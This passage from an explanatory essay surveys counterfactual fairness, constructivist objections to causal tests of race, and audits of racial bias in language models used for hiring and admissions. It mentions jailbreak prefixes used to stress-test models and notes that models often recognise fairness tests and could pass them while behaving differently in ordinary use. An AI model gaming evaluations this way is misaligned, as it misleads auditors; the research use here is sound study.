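Kilbertus and colleagues use two causal models to prove a similar result about allowed variables. Many fairness measures depend only on the joint distribution of race, the inputs, the outcome and the prediction, which is all we can learn from records. No such measure can determine in general whether the most accurate prediction exhibits unresolved discrimination.

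- In one, race affects an allowed variable, which alone determines how likely the outcome is. The best prediction uses only that variable.
- In the other, race affects the outcome itself, and a second variable reflects the outcome. The best prediction adds this variable to race.

Kilbertus and colleagues construct two causal models that produce the same joint distribution, but only the one in which the prediction uses race directly involves unresolved discrimination. An analyst could tell the models apart by assuming that causal influences never cancel out exactly. However, designers of fair predictions try to make those influences cancel.

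*Implementing Causal Perception* (Álvarez, 2026) shows how much one arrow in a causal graph can matter. In the study, two hypothetical credit officers agree about everything in the German Credit data except whether gender directly affects credit risk. Each officer uses their own causal model to predict the risk of 300 applicants and approves those with at least a 70% chance of being a good risk.

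| Officer's belief | Accuracy of ranking (AUC) | Women approved | Men approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender directly affects risk | 0.563 | 24.0% | 83.3% |
| Gender has no direct effect | 0.555 | 43.8% | 60.8% |

The officers disagree on 65 of the 300 applicants and on the effect of gender. Under the first officer's model, the approval rate would be 45 percentage points lower if every applicant were female than if every applicant were male. Under the second's, it would be about 10 points higher. Neither model predicts much better than random guessing, which would give an AUC of 0.5, and no real lender would use them. But the models are almost equally accurate, so the officers can't settle their disagreement from the data.

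Better data would help, but Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the equations in a causal model, even with experiments on every variable. They recommend treating the equations as conjectures that new evidence may overturn.

### Is counterfactual fairness just equal approval rates?

Some researchers have questioned whether the causal model adds anything. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity. Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group, which for a lender means equal approval rates.

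Half of their argument is that a counterfactually fair model approves every group at the same rate. If the background factors are independent of race, and changing race never changes the prediction, then predictions must have the same distribution in every group. A lender with unequal approval rates would therefore fail the test of counterfactual fairness without further analysis.

Anyone can also turn a model with equal approval rates across races into a counterfactually fair one. Rosenblatt and Witter declare the model's own output to be the background factor, which is independent of race because the approval rates are equal. A new model that repeats this factor cannot change when race does, so it is counterfactually fair according to the causal model they constructed.

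Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, rejects this step. Silva, who helped to write the original paper on counterfactual fairness, objects that giving a number the name "background factor" does not make it a cause of anything. The counterexample is a model that scores people by how far they are above or below the average for their own group:

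Ŷ = (X − μ<sub>A</sub>) / σ<sub>A</sub>,

where μ<sub>A</sub> and σ<sub>A</sub> are the mean and standard deviation of X in group A. If X follows a bell curve in each group, the scores have the same distribution in both. But whether the model is counterfactually fair depends on ρ, the correlation between the value of X that each person has and the value they would have had as a member of the other group. Take someone who is one standard deviation above their group's average. If ρ is 1, they would have been equally far above the other group's average. If ρ is 0.5, they would have been only half a standard deviation above it on average, with a wide spread around that. Nobody can measure ρ, because nobody observes the same person in both groups.

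Rosenblatt and Witter concede part of this. They cite earlier work showing that a model with equal approval rates need not be counterfactually fair when the causal model is already specified, and say that in their setting they may choose the causal model. That freedom makes their theorem true but of little use for a certificate. A lender that could choose its causal model freely could certify any model with equal approval rates, including one that selected people unfairly within each group. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a university that admits equal shares of women and men, but only those women who have faced fewer barriers.

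The claim that counterfactual fairness implies equal rates has exceptions too. Silva points out that a counterfactually fair model may use variables that are correlated with race but not caused by it. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, give a real example from COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They used an algorithm to infer possible causal graphs from the data, then chose among them using background knowledge. The graph they chose has no path from race to the score, so they conclude that COMPAS is counterfactually fair with respect to race. Yet African-American defendants were 25 percentage points more likely than others to get a high score. In the chosen graph, the whole difference comes from unobserved common causes.

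This verdict depends on the graph being correct. In an introductory example, Rho and colleagues themselves draw an arrow from race to prior criminal record, because a biased judge may treat the same act more strictly. If the COMPAS graph had that arrow and another from prior record to the score, race would have a path to the score, and the zero would no longer follow automatically.

Papers still disagree about whether counterfactual fairness is equivalent to demographic parity, which here means equal approval rates across races. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) accepts that the two are equivalent. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) instead proves, for one class of causal models, that counterfactual fairness amounts to demographic parity among people with the same value of an unobserved variable. Demographic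 parity has a practical advantage, since anyone with the decisions and the applicants' races can check it. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) also finds that, of the measures it compares, demographic parity is the most robust to biases in how the data were collected.

### Bounds and sensitivity analysis

Data that cannot give an exact answer may still narrow the range. The lender described earlier approves everyone with a high income, which 80% of white applicants and 40% of others have. Suppose nothing affects both race and income, and let p and q be the two groups' approval rates. The share of people whose decision would change with their race is then at least |p − q| and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For this lender, the share is between 40% and 80%, which shows that race has an effect through some path.

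Equal approval rates do not show that race has no effect. If both groups' rates were 50%, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Under this assumption, approval rates alone can disprove the claim that race has no effect through any path, but they can prove it only if the lender approves everyone or no one.

A causal graph can narrow the bounds. Rho and colleagues' method tries many combinations of hidden factors and equations that fit both the graph and the data, then reports the range that contains 95% of the answers. For COMPAS, the range for the part of the racial difference due to common causes was narrow, from 23 to 28 percentage points. The range for age was about 42 points wide, which Rho and colleagues considered too wide to support any conclusion.

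Newer work aims to make such bounds easier to obtain. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, show that any counterfactual question implies a partial order of causes, which is enough to calculate bounds without a full causal graph. They prove the bounds are tight, meaning that some causal model consistent with the data and the order reaches each end of the range, so only further assumptions could narrow it. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) trains a neural network on synthetic examples to estimate bounds for a new dataset without a fresh optimisation.

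Sensitivity analysis tests how wrong a causal model would have to be to change the verdict. Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019) apply it to the law school example in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*. They first build a model that is counterfactually fair if the unexplained parts of students' grades and exam scores are unrelated. They then suppose that a hidden factor affects both, allow a correlation of up to p<sub>max</sub> between the unexplained parts, and search for the correlation that makes the predictions most unfair. Repeating this for larger values of p<sub>max</sub> shows how quickly the guarantee weakens.

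Even with a lot of hidden confounding, fairness deteriorated less for these models than for ordinary ones, including those that merely left out the protected attributes. An auditor can also decide how much unfairness would be unacceptable and calculate the smallest correlation that could cause it. Experts on law schools would then have to judge whether a correlation that large is plausible.

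## Whether race can be changed while all else stays the same

Counterfactual fairness depends on what would have happened to an applicant if they had been of another race. Some critics object that nobody can change a person's race. Others argue that race shapes so much of a person's life that little would stay the same if it changed. A tester can still change the race entry on a form and run the program again, but the second objection affects what the result can show about racial discrimination.

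### No causation without manipulation

Many social scientists define causes by comparing potential outcomes. If Y<sub>t</sub>(u) is what happens to a person u with some treatment t, and Y<sub>c</sub>(u) is what happens to the same person without it, the effect of the treatment on that person is

Y<sub>t</sub>(u) − Y<sub>c</sub>(u).

Both terms concern the same person, so the treatment must be something the person could either have received or not. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, Kohler-Hausmann (2019) explains why the statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin thought race failed this requirement. Their slogan was "No causation without manipulation". Researchers can give or withhold a pill, but they cannot assign a loan applicant a different race on the day of the application.

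Race has affected the applicant since birth, so their schooling, job and address all come after the supposed treatment. Holding these constant leaves out part of the effect of race, while letting them vary means comparing two different lives. Kohler-Hausmann compares this to asking how many people would have taken the Washington Metro on 20 January 2017 if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated instead of Donald Trump. For Clinton to have been inaugurated, many earlier events would also have had to be different.

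The fact that researchers can't change a person's race in an experiment is not a strong objection by itself. Kohler-Hausmann agrees with the economist James Heckman that researchers can define an effect even if they can't measure it. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* gives the example of smoking. Researchers can't make people smoke, but they can compare smokers with otherwise similar non-smokers and infer that smoking causes disease. To do the same for race, they need to know what makes people of different races otherwise similar.

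### The constructivist objection

Constructivists hold that racial categories come from social history, not biology. In Kohler-Hausmann's account, practices such as slavery, colonisation and segregation turned certain features of appearance into markers of social position in the United States. This leads to an objection to causal tests of racial discrimination:

1. A causal test compares people who are alike in everything except race.
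2. Race consists partly of social position, history and the meanings that people attach to them.
3. Changing someone's race would therefore change many of the things that the test has to hold constant, or change what they mean.
4. A test could remove all these differences and compare only markers, such as skin colour or names. But without their social meaning, there would be nothing distinctively racial about responding to them.
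5. So either the test has no suitable pair to compare, or the comparison removes what makes racial discrimination wrong.

Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the third step by asking how being Germany instead of Uruguay affects a country. If we held history, institutions, language and culture constant, there would be no "Germanness" left to study.

Audit studies also face the problem of changing race alone. They send employers matched applicants, or matched résumés, that differ only in signs of race. Suppose both applicants have a high-school diploma. Because of segregation and neglect, schools in Black neighbourhoods are often worse, so an employer might assume that the Black applicant learned less. The researchers could give both applicants a diploma from a mostly white school, but the employer might then make other assumptions about how the Black applicant came to attend it. Kohler-Hausmann concludes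 that there is no race-neutral way to present a credential.

The fourth step depends on a comparison with freckles. A police officer who arrested people because of their freckles would be acting unfairly, but freckles do not mark a social group with a history of subordination. Phenomenal World's *Disparate Causes, pt. I* (2019) makes a similar point about names. An experiment might show that employers prefer Katies to Claires, but that preference would merely be odd. A preference for Greg over Jamal is racial discrimination because of facts about society outside the experiment.

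Kohler-Hausmann therefore treats discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and evaluates an act, as "brutality" does. In this account, an act is discriminatory if it acts on or reproduces some aspect of a social category in a morally objectionable way. Audit studies can still provide strong evidence of discrimination, but they do so because people already believe that applicants with the same credentials deserve the same treatment, not because the researchers have isolated race. The article's title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which the comedian Eddie Murphy, made up as a white man, gets a $50,000 bank loan without collateral, credit or identification. Viewers can see what is wrong with that without knowing exactly what race is.

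The second step is the most open to dispute. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* distinguishes thin from thick constructionism. According to the thin version, society created racial categories, but a person's race depends only on their appearance and ancestry. Researchers could then hold education constant without holding part of race constant, and the objection would be much weaker. According to the thick version, social conditions such as jobs and housing help to determine a person's race. The thick version seems to imply that people could change race by moving house, although its defenders reply that one such change is not enough. The thin version has trouble explaining how someone can pass as a member of another race. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related disagreement about whether race could exist without a social hierarchy.

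### Where race ends and other causes begin

Researchers often equate discrimination with the direct effect of race, which is what remains after they remove the effects that pass through other variables. Phenomenal World's *Direct Effects* (2020) argues that this effect depends on which variables they choose to treat as separate from race.

Suppose Black workers earn $5 an hour less than white workers, and $3 of this gap arises because employers steer Black workers into lower-paid kinds of work. The direct effect of race is $2 if an analyst includes the kind of work as a separate variable, and $5 if not. Two analysts could agree on every fact about how these wages came about and still report different amounts of discrimination, because they disagree only about whether a segregated labour market is part of how race works or distinct from it. Adding more variables, such as neighbourhood poverty,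 could reduce the direct effect to zero.

The analysts in this example have to decide what counts as race and what counts as one of its effects before they choose which variables to allow. Someone who allows a lender to use income accepts one way in which race affects decisions.

### Changing what the decision-maker perceives

Rubin later proposed a solution with the legal scholar James Greiner. As Kohler-Hausmann describes it, they study the person making the decision instead of the person it affects. The treatment is the decision-maker's perception of an applicant's race, which researchers can vary by changing the name on a résumé. The applicant's education and work history come before that perception, so researchers can hold them constant.

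A study of this kind solves the problems of manipulation and timing, but it leaves out every effect that race had on the applicant before the decision. That may be appropriate when the question is whether one employer discriminated, since the employer did not create the applicant's earlier disadvantages.

In *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that perceptions are no easier to separate. They imagine a society that believes in witches, where observers watch a woman mutter and wave a small stick. If she has warts and a pointed hat, they see a witch casting a spell. If not, they see a woman talking to herself and waving a stick. Her movements are the same in both cases, but her appearance changes what the observers think she is doing.

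Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors charged Black and white arrestees at similar rates when their files showed the same alleged offences, number of previous arrests and other details. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had limited effects on these decisions. They defined the effect as the average of

Y(b, x) − Y(w, x),

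where b and w stand for perceiving the arrestee as Black or white, and x is the rest of the file. The formula treats x as the same in both cases. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would replace it with bx in one case and wx in the other, to show that prosecutors read the file as a Black or a white person's record.

For example, a prosecutor who knows that Black people face a higher risk of arrest may be more surprised when a Black arrestee has no previous arrests than when a white arrestee has none. If both were arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black part of Brooklyn, the prosecutor may think the location unusual only for the white arrestee. Two people with matching files can therefore still differ in how unusual those files seem for someone of their race.

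Researchers could still show prosecutors two versions of a file and measure the effect of changing the stated race. The result would include any change in how the prosecutors interpreted the other details. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not oppose such tests, but they argue that the result cannot show whether there was discrimination without a view about which people prosecutors ought to treat alike.

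The philosopher Naftali Weinberger offers another reply, which *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* also examines. He treats a name as a signal of race, caused by race but not part of it. Researchers can then change only the name in an experiment and learn about one path by which race affects decisions. For this to work in general, a person's college, wealth and social status must also be signals of race and not parts of it. The paper counters that this amounts to accepting the thin version of constructionism, so the reply avoids the objection by rejecting the second step.

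### Separating race into parts

Maya Sen and Omar Wasow treat race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of components, some of which researchers can change. According to Kohler-Hausmann, their examples include a person's name, neighbourhood and dialect. Under this approach, no single experiment measures the effect of race as a whole, so a study of names measures only the effect of names.

Kohler-Hausmann doubts that the elements of race would keep the same effects if researchers changed them separately, because each gets its meaning from its relation to the others. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* gives the example of sending a city's employers a huge number of résumés from people called Jamal, which might change employers' beliefs about how common the name is among Black people. The experiment would then have changed the meaning it was trying to measure. A small study is unlikely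 to have this effect.

The same paper develops the bundle idea into a formal theory. It starts with a bird trained to peck at anything red. When the bird pecks at a crimson object, it is true both that it pecks because the object is crimson and that it pecks because the object is red. But a causal model normally requires modularity, which means that it must be possible to intervene on each variable separately. Nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson, so colour and shade cannot both be variables in the same model.

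The solution is to use two models, one with exact shades and one with broad colours, and an alignment that assigns each shade to a colour. The alignment is causally consistent if corresponding interventions have the same result in both models. For example, changing crimson to cyan must affect the bird's pecking in the same way as changing red to blue.

Race can play the same role as the broad colour. The detailed model contains a person's appearance, ancestry, name, education and so on, and the alignment determines which combinations correspond to which race. Changing someone's race means changing enough of these details to move them into another category. An audit study then measures the effect of race if

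P(callback | do(race<sub>1</sub>)) − P(callback | do(race<sub>2</sub>)) = P(callback | do(résumé<sub>1</sub>)) − P(callback | do(résumé<sub>2</sub>)).

In the best-known study that varied the names on résumés, by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, résumés with white-sounding names received 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. If changing the name counts as changing the applicant's race, the difference in callbacks is an effect of race and not only of names.

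This is a good answer to the claim that something socially constructed cannot be a cause, but it is not a neutral test of discrimination, and the paper does not present it as one. A résumé with the name "Jamal" instead of "Greg" is more likely to belong to a Black applicant, and so is one that lists Howard, a historically Black university, instead of Harvard. If employers respond differently to these two changes, there is no single effect of race, and researchers have to decide how to combine the results. They also have to decide which comparisons matter, because a Black applicant with the same résumé as a typical white applicant may be unusual among Black applicants.

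A finding of no effect is especially hard to interpret. The paper points out that to show that race has no effect, a study would have to compare all the racial subgroups whose treatment matters morally, not just the ones its résumés happen to represent.

### A race entry is not a person's race

These difficulties largely disappear if the question is only whether changing an entry on a form changes a program's output. A constructivist can accept the result of a paired test without assuming that anyone could change a person's race as easily as the entry.

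How a program treats other entries may still depend on race. A model trained on past hiring decisions, for example, might give less weight to a diploma if the applicant is Black. If this changes the decision, a paired test will show it. The rest of the form is the same string of values in both runs, whereas in a study of prosecutors it is hard to say what the researchers have held constant, because the meaning of a record changes with race.

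The constructivist objection applies when someone goes on to conclude that the model does not discriminate by race. Suppose a model ignores race and recommends prosecuting anyone with at least two previous arrests, but the police make an arrest for half of all offences by Black people and only a quarter of those by white people. Two arrests would then typically correspond to four offences by a Black person and eight by a white person, and the model would treat these two people alike even though it passes every paired test.

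Whether this is discrimination depends on whether people should get the same recommendation when they have the same number of arrests or when they have behaved in the same way. A model that corrected for the difference by requiring more arrests for Black people would fail the paired test. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think it would take a further moral argument to show that either model was discriminatory.

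The test also leaves out a broader causal question. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* separates the effect of belonging to a social category from the effect of the norms that define the category. Its example is a child, Oona, who is not allowed to watch *Game of Thrones*. We can ask whether she could watch it if she were an adult, or if society had different norms for children. Similarly, someone might ask what a lending model would do if race had never affected where people live. We cannot answer this by changing the race entry, because the model and its training data come from the society we have.

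### A model that penalises a historically Black college

Suppose a hiring model has no input for race and ignores names. It scores each applicant, subtracts 10 points if they attended a historically Black college, and recommends an interview for anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant with 65 points before any deduction gets an interview if they went to a mostly white college, but not if they went to a historically Black college of similar quality.

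The model is formally independent of race because it has no race input to change. A résumé study that changed only names would also find no effect, but one that changed only the college would reveal the penalty. The dispute is about whether the penalty is an effect of race.

If college is merely correlated with race, the model does not respond to race, and the employer could point out that white graduates of the same college lose 10 points too. If college is a signal of race, or one of the sticks in the bundle that makes up race, the model responds to race through college. Under causal abstraction, whether the model responds to race depends on the alignment between race and the applicant's features. If education helps to constitute race, changing the college can be one way of changing an applicant's race. Changing the name can be another, but this model responds only to the college. An auditor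 would have to decide whether that response is enough to count as an effect of race.

The penalty for white graduates does not settle the matter, because an employer who penalises them for attending a historically Black university may be penalising a connection with Black people. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* suggests that a white person's choice to attend such a university has racial meaning even though it does not change the person's race.

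Kohler-Hausmann discusses a similar problem with pregnancy. Suppose an employer dismisses a pregnant woman and says the reason is her need for physical accommodations at work, not her pregnancy. Those needs are part of pregnancy, so the employer has not identified a separate reason. Race and college are less closely connected, because many Black applicants went to other colleges. But historically Black colleges owe their existence and identity to racial exclusion, so it is hard to say that a penalty for attending one has nothing to do with race.

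Hu (2022), in *What is "Race" in Algorithmic Discrimination on the Basis of Race?*, asks more generally when a decision based on something correlated with race is a decision based on race. Hu argues that a constructivist theory of race can answer this question and that distinguishing among the causal effects of race cannot. With such a theory, an auditor could call the college penalty racial discrimination without finding a race variable inside the model. But the auditor would need to defend an account of what the college means and why the penalty is unfair. An employer might respond that graduates of the college perform worse at work, but even if that were true, it would not show that the penalty was fair.

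Suppose the model scores applicants' photographs and deducts points for locs, a hairstyle associated with Black people. If a tester gave a Black and a white applicant the same locs, both would lose the same number of points, and the tester would find no difference by race. If the tester let hairstyles vary as they do among real applicants, Black applicants would lose more points on average.

The choice between these tests resembles one in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, where a man and a woman go to identical job interviews in identical skirts, but an employer may see only the man's as unconventional. The paper argues that researchers can regard clothing as part of gender and still hold it constant if they think a man and a woman in skirts deserve the same treatment. Similarly, giving both applicants locs is a reasonable test of whether the model is harsher on Black people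 with locs than on white people with locs, but it does not test whether marking down locs is itself a form of racial discrimination.

To rule out these penalties, an employer could treat college and hairstyle as protected attributes, much as Darwiche and Hirth treat an applicant's hometown. The methods for checking a race entry would then work for a college entry too, and a single pair of applications would be enough to show that this hiring model fails. A photograph is harder to check because hairstyle is not a separate entry, and a tester who changes it cannot be certain that everything else in the picture has stayed the same.

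## Language models, where race is read from text

An employer can paste a CV into a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, and ask whether to interview the applicant. The CV has no entry for race that a tester could change. But the applicant's name, college, clubs and way of writing may carry information about race, and any of them could affect the answer.

The formal claim that race is never a cause compares f(x, a) with f(x, a′), which requires dividing an application into race, a, and everything else, x. A CV does not divide so neatly, so testers must first decide which pairs of CVs count as differing only in race. One tester might change the name Greg to Jamal, another might state the applicant's race in a sentence, and a third might replace one college with another. These are tests of different claims, and a model can pass one and fail another.

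A language model also has a practically unlimited number of possible inputs. In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024) put the number of possible prompts (the texts a user can give a model) at about 10<sup>10,000</sup>, for prompts of up to about 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words). For some prompts the output should depend on race, such as a prompt that asks which race an applicant stated. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore leave out prompts to which the protected attribute is relevant. A claim about a language model has to specify a task, such as screening CVs under particular instructions, and it will not carry over to the same model's lending decisions or advice.

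Language models usually choose each token partly at random. Suppose a model approves an applicant half the time, whatever their name. Two runs will then disagree half the time even if the tester changes nothing, so one pair of different answers doesn't prove that the name matters. The tester has to compare probabilities instead, as in Datta and colleagues' definition of noninterference. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one percentage point, the tester would need to run the model about 39,000 times with each name. Auditors often reduce the randomness by setting the temperature parameter to zero, but Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) warn in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* that some can remain even then.

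### Audits that change the name

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except for a distinctively Black or white name. Each model considered 24,024 pairs for real US job postings and answered yes or no to a phone screen. GPT-3.5, from 2023, chose white candidates 2.12 percentage points more often, a larger gap than the 1.6 points in a field experiment with human recruiters at 108 large US firms. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four had no significant gap. Two of the nine results were no longer significant after a correction for testing 14 models.

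These averages leave out most of the cases in which the name mattered, because differences in opposite directions cancel out. With GPT-3.5, 953 pairs favoured the white candidate and 443 favoured the Black candidate, so the decision differed in 5.8% of pairs. The later model with the fewest differences had 547, or 2.3% of pairs. Unless leftover randomness caused all of these differences, the claim that names never affect decisions is false for every model, including the four with no significant gap.

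Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations, stating candidates' race outright. The models trained to follow instructions selected Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates, an effect similar to eight more months of education. Human employers in past experiments gave Black candidates 32% fewer positive responses.

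Wang and colleagues also compared ten of the models with earlier versions trained only to predict text. The later training to adapt the models to human preferences made the advantage for Black candidates about five times as large. It also introduced an extra penalty for Black candidates whose profiles listed no work experience, so the effect of race depended on the rest of the application.

Other audits have found effects in the opposite direction. In *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked Gemma 2B, a small Google model, to decide on hypothetical university applications. It admitted 26% more applicants with white names than applicants with Black names. But when the prompt stated an applicant's race instead of giving a name, the model admitted 57% of Black applicants and 19% of white applicants.

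Audits of advice and salaries have also produced conflicting results. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes one audit in which advice across 42 prompt templates was least favourable for Black women's names. In another audit, which used 750,000 prompts, hiring and salary recommendations favoured white women's names.

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether the question's format could explain such conflicts. They sent five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four applicants. None of 36 planned comparisons between demographic groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 points.

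Vohra and Ravikiran's results are hard to compare directly with Gao and colleagues' results. The two audits share only one model, Qwen3.5-397B, and they used different names, profiles and instructions. Gao and colleagues found a gap of 1.04 points in favour of Black names for that model, but Vohra and Ravikiran's main results pool all five of the models they tested.

The format did matter in other ways. Applicants at the top of a list gained an average of 0.11 places in the ranking, an effect at least comparable to any effect of race or gender. When four applications differed only in the names, or only in a hobby or neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked what the requests with different names were for, the models described them as tests of fairness or bias 89% of the time. A model could pass a test this obvious and still respond to names in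 ordinary use, so the researchers also varied the applicants' qualifications to disguise the test.

Adding realistic details to a prompt can also bring back a gap that seemed to have gone. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told models not to discriminate. With simple prompts, four open models had gaps of about two points or less between Black and white candidates. After the researchers added a description of Meta and its culture, Mistral Small 24B's interview rate was 11 points higher for Black candidates than for white candidates. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points in the same setting.

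Asking these three models to reason before answering removed the gap, but the gap returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested the models before adding that instruction would have missed the gap.

### What else changes with a name

Names can also suggest social class or how foreign someone is. Vohra and Ravikiran acknowledge that their audit cannot separate class from race. If a model marks down a name because it associates the name with poverty, whether that is an effect of race depends on how the earlier dispute about signals of race is settled.

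Changing a name also changes the text, and language models can be sensitive to almost any change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested this with 919 medical questions in *Compared to What?*. DeepSeek-R1 gave a different answer 14.9% of the time when they changed the patient's gender, and 14.1% of the time when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning.

Yang and colleagues therefore compared each demographic change with paraphrases that alter a similar share of the text. They tested two Llama models on 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, a benchmark for discrimination in important decisions. For the larger model, describing someone as Black instead of white multiplied the odds of a favourable decision by about 2.7. But none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing.

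The comparison shows whether a model is especially sensitive to race, but it doesn't show that race is never a cause. If a model has no randomness and changing only the name reverses its decision, the name was a but-for cause, even if moving a comma would also have reversed the decision. A model whose decisions often change after harmless rewording is very unlikely to make the same decision for every possible name.

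Deleting names leaves other signals in place. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study in which nine open models could still infer demographic identity from the prose of CVs after identifying details were removed. Dialect can also matter. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026), four models chose to continue African American English in standard English 50% to 70% of the time, but made the opposite switch only 20% to 40% of the time.

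Karvonen and Marks tested how college affiliation affected the models' choices by adding an alumni group to anonymous CVs. Some CVs mentioned Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college could also signal prestige or a field of study, so this result alone does not show that the models were responding to race.

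### Certifying a distribution of prompts

According to Chaudhary and colleagues, the solvers that can check every input to a small network become too imprecise on language models to reach a conclusion. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), calls it "futile" to check whether responses are fair on all inputs. The researchers instead estimate how often a model's responses are unbiased over a defined distribution of prompts. Their method, LLMCert-B, needs only black-box access. It

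1. starts with prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention, such as two requests to agree or disagree with a stereotype, one about Black people and one about white people;
2. draws a random prefix and adds it to all of them;
3. runs the model on each prompt and uses a bias detector to compare the responses; and
4. repeats this with new prefixes, then calculates bounds on the probability that the responses will be unbiased for another prefix from the same distribution.

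Some prefixes are random tokens. Others mix and alter jailbreaks, which are instructions that people have written to get around a model's safety training.

The bounds come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which is exact for independent samples. If the responses are unbiased for all n prefixes, the 95% bounds on the probability are

0.025<sup>1/n</sup> and 1.

Chaudhary and colleagues used 50 samples for each certificate, so even if all 50 are unbiased, the certificate guarantees only that the probability of an unbiased response is at least about 93%. Raising that lower bound to 99.9% would take about 3,700 samples, all unbiased.

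The choice of prefixes can make a large difference. On racial stereotypes, the average bounds for GPT-3.5 were 93% and 100% with random tokens, but 66% and 88% with mixed jailbreaks. For GPT-4, they were 93% and 100% with both, partly because it sometimes refused to answer, and the method counts refusals for both groups as unbiased. Newer models have since replaced both, but any certificate of this kind still depends on the prefixes and the bias detector.

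A certificate of this kind does not guarantee how a model will behave on every prompt. Its bounds could be correct even if one prefix in a million made the model favour white people, and someone who knew that prefix could use it every time.

The same calculation works for hiring decisions. GPT-3.5 made the same decision for both candidates in 22,628 of Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs. If the pairs were independent, the 95% bounds on this share would be about 93.9% and 94.5%. The real uncertainty is slightly greater because each job posting appears in four pairs. An employer that used the same instructions and received similar applications could use such a result to estimate how often a name would change the decision. The estimate may be too low or too high because real applicants may differ from the fictitious profiles.

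### Removing race inside the model

With white-box access, researchers can also try to stop a model from using race. A language model represents each token as a long list of activations, which we can think of as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Karvonen and Marks look for a direction in this space that separates Black from white applicants. At each layer of the model, they

1. average the activations for artificial prompts about Black people, and do the same for white people;
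2. subtract one average from the other, adjust for how much each activation normally varies, and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction u;
3. find the midpoint, b, between the two groups along that direction; and
4. move each activation vector v to the midpoint while the model is running.

The last step replaces v with

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u,

where ⟨v, u⟩ is the position of v along u. For example, if the average position is 3 for white people and −1 for Black people, the midpoint is 1. The correction moves every token to 1 along this direction, whichever group the applicant belongs to.

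In Karvonen and Marks's tests of four open models, this usually reduced the gap in interview rates to less than one percentage point, and always to less than 2.5. The directions came from artificial prompts but also worked on real CVs. The intervention also reduced the gap between colleges, which is evidence that the models had been using college partly as a signal of race. It lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B.

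Nguyen and Tan had less success with a different method. They searched Gemma 2B for a race subspace, a set of directions that together carry information about race. They wanted copying this part of one applicant's activations into another's to have the same effect on the decision as swapping their names. In admissions, the best subspace matched the effect of swapping names up to 85% of the time. To remove the influence of race, they replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. The table shows the acceptance rates before and after this change, which used a subspace learned from admissions prompts in ordinary prose.

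| Prompt | Black: before | White: before | Black: after | White: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions, ordinary prose | 49.75% | 62.00% | 62.75% | 57.50% |
| Hiring | 60.75% | 70.50% | 70.00% | 70.75% |
| Admissions, bulleted list | 37.25% | 44.25% | 5.25% | 3.75% |
| Admissions, race stated | 57.00% | 18.75% | 76.25% | 68.75% |

In the original setting, a 12-point gap favouring white applicants became a 5-point gap favouring Black applicants. The method worked well for hiring, but when the same kind of admissions information appeared in a list, the model rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated race, the gap narrowed, but averaging all the activations in that layer narrowed it about as much, so the improvement may have had little to do with the race subspace.

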